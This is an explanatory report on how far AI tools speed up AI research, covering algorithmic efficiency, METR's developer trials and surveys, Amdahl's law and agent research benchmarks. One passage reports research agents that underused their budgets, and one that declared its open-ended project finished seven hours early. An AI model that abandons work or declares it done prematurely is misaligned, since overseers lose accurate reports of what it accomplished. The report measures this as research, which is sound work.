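Multiplying these two gains by 2.6 for everything else gives a total gain of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. This is a little below the 2.5 that Cunningham and colleagues cite from the same research. The two improvements that depend on scale account for about ten of the nearly twelve doublings. The estimated total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

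The measured efficiency of algorithms can therefore keep rising even when nobody has a new idea. If a company adopts the transformer and then only makes its training runs larger each year, its measured gain over an LSTM trained with the same compute will grow every year, even though its method hasn't changed. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one current type of transformer becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with the LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

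This evidence is suggestive but thin. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The largest LSTM had only about 20 million weights, and better tuning might have made large ones more competitive. The study also stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on data. However, the two scale-dependent improvements would still account for most of the gain if the difference between the slopes were 25 per cent larger or smaller than estimated.

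### Forecasts that hold compute fixed

Forecasts for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips use a return to research estimated from years when training compute was growing four- to fivefold annually. If some of the efficiency gain in those years came from larger training runs, the estimate overstates the return to research, and progress with fixed compute would be slower than forecast. Epoch AI's Ho says he knows of no model of a software-driven explosion that explicitly corrects for this.

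With fixed compute, the advantage of existing methods stops growing, but progress can continue because new methods can still bring large gains. Researchers had to invent the transformer before anyone could scale it up. A company with 2023 levels of compute that still used LSTMs could gain the whole 352-fold saving by switching to transformers, without buying any chips.

How fast such a company could progress would depend on how many discoveries as important as the transformer remain, and on whether researchers could recognise them in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues think the difficulty of recognising them could be a serious obstacle. A method that works very well at large scale may look unremarkable at small scale, or even worse than the existing one.

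Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the input that produces algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. They also assume that software progress can't sustain its own acceleration, so their result isn't evidence that it can't.

Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which suggests that compute growth doesn't fully explain progress. He thinks better data explains the improvement more easily than a few methods that work best at scale do.

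### The change of pace in 2024

The industry's best models started improving faster well before the reports of large productivity gains in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the top score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the increase in the rate of improvement at 90 per cent. The earlier rate is uncertain because scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The method in Epoch AI's paper on detecting accelerations searches for a single break, so a gradual change might look like a sudden one.

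AI models have improved at roughly the same pace since 2024. On Epoch AI's industry-wide index, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 166 two years later. The average gain is roughly 14 to 16 points a year, depending on which models one compares. Coding agents improved enormously during those two years, but the index shows no clear second acceleration. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast, because METR used Anthropic's own index and included unreleased models.

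Before April 2024, the index rose more slowly than the record of compute would predict. If each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, compute growing 4.5-fold a year should add almost 10 points a year, even without better algorithms. The index gained only 8 points a year. Perhaps the best models' training compute grew more slowly than the long-run trend in those years, or perhaps one of the estimates is wrong.

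METR's time horizons also started growing faster. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR reported a doubling time of 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These correspond to growth by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. The periods overlap, so the 196-day average includes the recent fast growth. Epoch AI found a much smaller acceleration of 40 per cent in METR's series from October 2024, so the estimated acceleration depends heavily on how one fits the trend.

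The most recent horizons are also the least reliable. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in its January update, but the best models soon outgrew the new set too. They reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. That is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by only a few days. The lack of long tasks matters more, because without them METR's series cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed since spring 2026.

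The two measures that show an acceleration in the same year could share the same distortion, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues. The size of an ECI point also depends on modelling assumptions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a technique from educational testing that compares students who took different exams. On such a scale, a rise from 140 to 150 need not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 150 to 160. Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical model in November 2026, so later scores may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

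### Why AI tools probably didn't cause it

The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, usually ones whose answers a program can check, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

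Since then, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, but the best score among models without reasoning has risen by only 6, according to Epoch AI. That is no faster than before the break. If AI tools had sped up all kinds of AI research, models without reasoning should probably have improved faster too, unless companies had stopped putting much effort into them.

The timing also makes AI tools an unlikely cause. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, says the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers at AI companies any real help. He dates that help to models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. His dating relies on anecdotes, and some researchers may have benefited earlier, but it is hard to see how the much weaker tools of early 2024 could have nearly doubled the pace of progress.

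Reinforcement learning may have given progress only a temporary boost. Companies used so little of it at first that they could increase the amount many times over without spending much. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. The ECI showed no clear slowdown up to September 2026. The post also points out that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 without compute growing any faster than before. A new method can therefore speed up progress without faster growth in compute, though this doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

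Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Models are easiest to train by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and much of the evidence for acceleration comes from benchmarks in those fields.

AI tools could still have contributed to progress since 2024. Continuing to gain 15 points a year takes growing research effort, and AI tools may now provide some of that growth. The ECI trend would look the same if the growth came entirely from more researchers and more chips.

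## How much faster do AI tools make the people who use them?

Measuring task uplift requires knowing how long the same work would have taken without AI. Nobody can observe this directly, because a programmer who has fixed a bug with AI can't fix it again for the first time without it. A company can count what its engineers produce or ask them how much AI helps, but either way it has to guess the unaided time. A randomised trial estimates it by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI, then comparing how long the two groups of tasks take.

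### The early-2025 trial

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the programmers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

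The developers listed real jobs that needed doing, mostly bug fixes and new features, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They predicted how long each job would take with AI and without it. Each job was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 jobs, recorded their screens and reported their hours.

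Jobs took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. The raw difference was 34 per cent, but the AI jobs happened to be slightly harder, and the lower figure corrects for that using the developers' predictions. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

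The developers' predictions correlated fairly well with the actual times (at about 0.6), so they generally knew which jobs were long, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

The screen recordings give some idea of why. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the projects' size and the AI's unreliability. That evidence is only suggestive because the study had just 16 developers.

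Those explanations also limit how widely the result applies. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might speed people up a lot on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial also covered short programming jobs, so it couldn't show how much AI helps with designing an experiment or with work an agent does alone for hours. The tools are also long out of date. By Anthropic's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take people about an hour and a half, while Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year later. The 19 per cent slowdown no longer describes current tools, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between what people believed and what happened is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

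### Why the second trial broke down

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February but warned against relying on them. The last column of the table converts each change in time into a speed.

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
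| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

At face value, AI had gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up a little, but both later intervals include no effect.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the study. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those METR surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared going without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

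Holding back tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts three of them to 12 minutes but doesn't help with the other seven. AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 14.6, so the developer is about 1.4 times as fast. If he holds back those three tasks, the trial will find no speedup.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. Only a minority of developers and tasks were missing from the data, which limits the bias, but the missing developers are the most eager users of AI and so perhaps the most similar to an AI company's staff. Coding agents also made time harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how much time they had spent on each task.

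### A fast website is not a month's work

METR then tried a more careful survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It ran the survey between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, including how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question.

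Gains in speed and gains in value differ because people choose different work once AI makes some tasks faster. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose the website takes her four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours, the same week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so she is 3.9 times as productive when measured by speed.

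But without AI, she would never have spent 120 hours on a website. She would have put those four hours into her ordinary work, so her gain depends on how much more the website is worth than four hours of that work. If it is as useful as eight hours of ordinary work, her week was worth 44 hours instead of 40, a gain of 10 per cent. The figure of 3.9 would be right only if the website were worth three full weeks of her research.

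METR (2026) cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27 per cent of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have happened. In the same study, METR estimated time savings from 5,305 records of seven of its employees working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task, and METR compared that with the time the employee had spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

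METR treats those numbers as a soft upper limit on what the employees gained, because they include minor extra tasks and leave out the hours when people worked without the agent. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall. The model also tended to overestimate how long tasks would have taken without the agent. When METR asked several of the employees to estimate their own speedup at the end of the day, all their estimates were lower than the model's.

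Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed for its May survey replied, and people who have thought a lot about AI, or have unusual views about it, were probably more likely to finish a long questionnaire. Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. This may have made their estimates more accurate, or they may have overcorrected.

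### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic employees reported much higher numbers, about four times in the March 2026 poll and about 12 times by October. The March poll, on Claude Mythos Preview, asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the website problem if respondents read the question closely. The Indian Express reported that the October figure came from informal Slack polls and was double what employees had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

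METR gave the October polls little weight. In the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

Even a careful respondent might not know what "four times as productive" means. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines the strictest meaning as that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if all its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. A weaker meaning is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The number could also mean that AI is as useful as quadrupling the staff, which is worth much less than making everyone four times as fast. Using the strictest meaning, Redwood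 guessed with low confidence that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's technical staff 1.55 times as productive.

People who answer survey questions quickly may also be remembering their best days. Anthropic describes an engineer who asked Claude to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of jobs. Claude solved in about two hours what would normally have taken two or three days. If that saved the engineer 18 hours, and AI made no difference to the other 38 hours of the week, the engineer would have been ten times as fast on that problem but only 1.45 times as productive over the week. Another Anthropic employee described days when everything works and AI seems better and faster than the employee will ever be, and other days when "everything breaks". METR suspects that respondents to its survey would have given lower numbers if they had thought for longer.

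### What eight times as much code is worth

Counts of AI-written code at least don't depend on anyone's memory. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. If Claude writes 80 per cent of the lines, engineers may be producing five times as much as before, or the same amount with less typing. Redwood Research has guessed that even a 90 per cent share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. One reader objected that engineers are still responsible for what they merge, so this explanation would require the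 quality of merged code to have fallen a long way. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but is about as good now. This doesn't show that the extra code is valuable, since well-written code can still do something nobody much needs.

The eightfold rise in code per engineer is more informative. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies for a researcher's total output. He assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, the uplift is then

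uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time that was spent coding. Eight times as much code doesn't produce eight times as much research, because the thinking, reading and writing that go with it haven't increased.

Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for that other work, because the amount of code people produce already reflects how they have chosen to spend their time.

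| Can extra code replace other research work? | Implied speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers stop coding once they have enough and turn to that other work. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of their time. If extra code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup explains the same amount of code.

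The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding, which Kwa set at half after asking people what seemed reasonable. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share is 30 per cent and 4.3 if it is 70 per cent.

It also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times. Kwa's estimate then falls to about 2 in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also write code they barely need, or write more code because working with agents is fun. After weighing all this, Kwa settled on about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

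Kwa and Redwood estimate roughly the same thing at roughly the same time, and get 2.5 and 1.55. Most of the answers about value in METR's survey are in that range or just below it. An uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for researchers at a leading AI company in spring 2026. That is still large, though well short of the fourfold gain those researchers reported.

### Errors in the other direction

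Despite these problems, some estimates may be too low. METR's second trial lost the people and tasks that stood to gain most. Its design also suited people who do one task at a time, which is no longer how the heaviest users work. In METR's study of Claude Code records, the employee with the largest time savings averaged more than two agents running at once, while the others mostly ran one. METR concluded that trials like its own may understate what AI can do, although the extra tasks that people run in parallel may be worth less.

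Kwa's calculation counts only AI's help with coding. If AI made the rest of a researcher's job just 1.3 times as productive, his simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. A comparison limited to the tasks people did before AI would also miss valuable work that became practical only with AI, such as the 800 software fixes that Claude made at Anthropic in April.

It is clearer that the speedup from AI tools is growing than how large it is. Respondents to METR's survey put the value of AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The developers who took part in both of METR's trials were probably slower with AI in the first and faster with it in the second. Code merged per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

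Exaggeration by a constant factor doesn't affect the trend. If Anthropic's staff always report double their real gain, the true figures are 2 and 6 rather than 4 and 12, and uplift has still tripled. But the exaggeration may well be growing, because people take on more low-value work as tasks take less time, and Kwa expects people to get worse at judging how to spend their time as uplift increases. Uplift therefore probably less than tripled between March and October.

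The code figures are more reliable. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, and Kwa's impression is that newer models aren't much wordier than the ones they replaced, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise from 2.5 to 8. By his simple formula, that rise increases a researcher's uplift from about 1.6 to 2.8 in two quarters.

The survey's trend is weaker evidence, because the same people gave both answers at the same time and relied on memory for 2025. The 2025 figure also covers the months of METR's first trial, when experienced developers thought AI was helping them but it was actually slowing them down. If respondents exaggerated more about 2025 than about 2026, the real increase was larger than the survey suggests.

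All of METR's trial and survey data predate the models behind the twelvefold claim. In November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's investigation, writing that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

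## Why can research speed up less than the people doing it?

Suppose a project takes a research team 100 days, with 30 spent coding and the rest spent reading, planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If an AI tool makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes 3 days, but everything else still takes 70. The team finishes in 73 days, 1.37 times as fast as before. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 70 days, so better coding tools could never make the team more than 1.43 times as fast.

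Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the improved step, and s is how many times faster that step has become. The faster a step gets, the less the project gains from speeding it up further. Once coding takes 3 days out of 73, making it another 1 per cent faster speeds up the project by only about 0.04 per cent.

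Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, but researchers can do more of the work that has become faster. Someone who would once have spent a week deciding which of ten ideas to test might now have an agent write the code for all ten. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain for Anthropic's researchers depends on this kind of swap, because with coding taking half of their time, the law would limit the gain to twofold.

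The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model of research that covers both cases. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which people change the mix of two inputs when their relative cost changes by one per cent. In the notation used here, with s measuring output per dollar, his result becomes

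speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it approaches Kwa's formula, s^p. The table shows the gain for a team that spent 30 per cent of its time coding.

| How easily extra code replaces other work (σ) | Coding 10 times as productive | Coding free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not at all) | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 0.25 | 1.46 times | 1.61 times |
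| 0.5 | 1.58 times | 2.04 times |
| 1 | 2.0 times | No limit |

### When the slow steps change too

The usual reply to Amdahl's law is that p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, doesn't stay fixed. People move to the steps that delay the rest, reorganise the work around the new tools, and then automate some of the slow steps. If AI made 60 per cent of the team's original work ten times faster, instead of 30 per cent, the project would go 2.17 times as fast even with no substitution, which is a bigger gain than the team could get from instant coding alone. In his more general model, Benjamin Jones also finds that making AI better at a fixed set of tasks brings diminishing gains, but that each gain is worth more if AI does a larger share of the tasks.

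Anthropic uses a version of this reply to argue that Claude could greatly speed up research even if it never learned to choose good research directions. People would spend most of their time choosing directions, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. If choosing directions were 5 per cent of the original work and everything else took no time, Amdahl's law would allow a 20-fold speedup. But everything else includes waiting for experiments, which need computing power as well as labour.

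Reorganising a company is also slow. Mert Demirer, an economist who studies AI coding tools, recommends smaller teams and moving people to the later stages of software development, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Those changes can mean retraining or hiring staff. AI can also add to the slow work, because someone has to check its output. So we need data to tell how much of the gain remains in practice.

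### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone.

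With all these tools, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of related changes). But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that people can install).

Comparing commits with releases is slightly unfair, because the agents that work alone can't publish releases. The other two kinds of tool raised commits by 140 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, which is still a large gap. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. If research had the same elasticity, a tenfold increase in coding would give the team in the table a gain of 1.46 times, not much more than under Amdahl's law.

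The extra software hasn't attracted many extra users either. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them.

AI companies could lose less than the average GitHub developer, because they don't need the public to download each improvement and because one good change to a training method can make up for a lot of wasted code. Counting releases also misses any increase in what each release contains. The study excludes most internal company software, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly. The study is good evidence that a large rise in code can produce a small rise in finished work, but the 30 per cent figure shouldn't be applied directly to AI research.

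### A firm that doubled its output

Evidence from inside a company is more encouraging. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the firm accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the firm's developers, from before most of them used AI until April 2026.

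Over ten months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. On the firm's own measure, the increase was a factor of 2.31. A developer's output rose by only about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. It is harder to tell how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to adopt it and how heavily to use it. The main estimate from He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is 1.46 times. The firm was also unusually favourable for AI because it set no limits on use, and the gains were much larger in code started since 2022 than in older code.

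Reviewing the work was the main difficulty. The firm's pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers covered most of the rest.

So the firm dealt with its slow step partly by automating it and partly by doing less of it. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests quality didn't collapse. Subtler problems, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify, might take longer to show up. The same trend may be starting elsewhere. In public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that changes with signs of AI authorship received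 less human review than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

Anthropic has run into the same constraint. It says human code review became a new bottleneck as its engineers merged more code, and that staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change, which helps, but in Anthropic's test on old code, it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

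### Picking the low apples

By Amdahl's law, the tasks AI can't do limit how much it can speed up each project. AI agents may also run out of discoveries they can make. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples. An agent is like a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while people are slower but can reach the whole tree.

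If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first part is the low apples, which both humans and agents can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only humans can pick. The x's are the amounts spent on humans (H) and agents (A), and the r's are how quickly that spending finds apples. Agents can't pick the high apples, however large x_A gets.

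Suppose the agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples and, per dollar, picks ten times as fast as a person. It should work first because it picks more for the money, but each dollar buys fewer apples as the low branches empty. With these numbers, the company should go back to paying people once the agent has picked five-sixths of the apples it can reach, or a third of the whole tree. An identical second run would pick less than 6 per cent of the original apples. So running an agent twice needn't double the gain, even if one run does as much as a human expert would for the same money.

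Once an agent has found all the improvements it can, people keep finding more at the same proportional rate as before, so the agent has moved progress forward once without permanently speeding it up. Each new model can then find another batch of improvements that were beyond the last one. If each batch equaled three months of ordinary progress and a better model arrived every six months, the company would make nine months' progress every six months, a progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier would rise further only if the batches got larger or the models came faster. For agents to sustain an acceleration without people, each generation has to improve the next by more than the previous generation improved it.

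Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had an agent work for two days on the code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, cutting the time to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed them all, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. From cases like this, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents in March 2026 could contribute between a week and a month of expert work to a well-studied problem before getting stuck.

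The model leaves out people who use agents as assistants, which is how most AI researchers work. It also assumes the tree is fixed. A human discovery such as the transformer makes many smaller improvements possible for agents to find, so agents might keep contributing for as long as people keep making discoveries.

### A method people had already made 33 times faster

The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that Gundlach used to estimate algorithmic progress, is a good test because every entrant has to reach the same standard on the same eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, a 33-fold speedup.

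To estimate how much human work went into these training-speed records, METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model judge the effort behind each record. For the later records, people needed roughly 16 hours of work to cut training time by 1 per cent, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went on ideas that failed. The cost of each 1 per cent cut hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, although METR doubts that it would stay so steady over a wider range.

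METR then gave six AI models the 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days trying to beat it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up on retesting. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have improved it by about 4 per cent.

The agents did better relative to people on smaller budgets. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which it and a human would achieve the same improvement. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Above those budgets, people achieved more for the same money. The apple-picking model predicts this pattern, but the dollar figures are uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if a 1 per cent improvement costs $10,000 of human work, but only $120 if it costs $1,000.

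Many of the agents' ideas were also of limited use. The contest's maintainer considered about 70 per cent of them worth adopting, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He was more impressed by GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data. Human entrants had found some much deeper ideas, including Muon, a training method that several companies now use in large models.

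Shallow ideas can add up to a large speedup. METR classified the first 77 records and found that shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup up to then. AI systems had helped set four of those records, none with a deep idea, but the ideas behind recent human records weren't clearly deeper. If most progress comes from modest improvements, agents that find only modest improvements could produce much of it.

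The test probably underestimates agents in other ways. Its starting point already included AI contributions, so some of the easiest improvements had already been made. METR's setup wasted money on experiments, although METR thinks a cheaper setup wouldn't have changed the final speedups much. The agents also worked alone, so the result doesn't measure how much they could help a human entrant. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

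### Why a 52-fold speedup can be easier than 1 per cent

In another test, Anthropic gives each model it releases the code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

The size of a speedup depends heavily on the starting code. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make Anthropic's code 4 times as fast. In the late stages of the NanoGPT contest, the same amount of work would cut training time by half a per cent at most. Nobody had already optimized Anthropic's code, while METR's agents started with code that about three dozen people had been improving for nearly two years. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speedup in real training. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative,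 because the task stayed the same while the models changed.

The task also suits agents because someone else has chosen the goal and a program can score every attempt. An agent can rewrite the code, time it, keep what works and repeat this hundreds of times. Anthropic found a similarly large gain in a safety project with a clear measure of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while a group of agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours. But people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

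Agents use their time less well when they have no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that worked on open research questions and spent less than half of their budgets for using AI models. One rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then never changed its approach again, although it had 110 hours left. The other declared its project finished seven hours early.

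Even when results can be scored, using more computing power doesn't reliably improve them. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each trained a language model. The best result closed 76 per cent of the gap to a version made by the chip company NVIDIA. But agents that used more computing power didn't produce models that people rated more highly. One agent used 19 hours of chip time and produced a better-rated model than two others that used about 1,000 hours each. This compares different agents, so it doesn't show that any one of them had reached its limit.

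The newest agents seem able to keep improving their work for longer. *Infrathon* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on making AI software run faster. In nine of twelve comparisons, one long run beat the best of several short runs that together used the same amount of chip time. In a wider set of runs, many agents made only small refinements in the second half, but some still found substantial improvements.

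*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best recent evidence against a low ceiling on the speedup. Models and human experts worked on the same research problems by choosing experiments for a separate coding agent to run. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with less than half the computing time, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. It was therefore choosing experiments well, though Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked problems with quick feedback and easily checked results.

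Since December 2025, the best models have doubled their efficiency with computing time on these problems about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of computing time, have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

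## Does cheaper experimentation remove the limit set by computing power?

An experiment takes up both a researcher's time, for writing the code, launching the run and reading the results, and chip time, for the run itself. Suppose the researcher's part takes two days and the run takes three. If an AI agent cuts her part to two hours, she gets an answer in just over three days instead of five, and she can prepare many more experiments. But if her company's chips were already busy day and night, the company can't complete more experiments in a month than before, and the extra ones wait in a queue.

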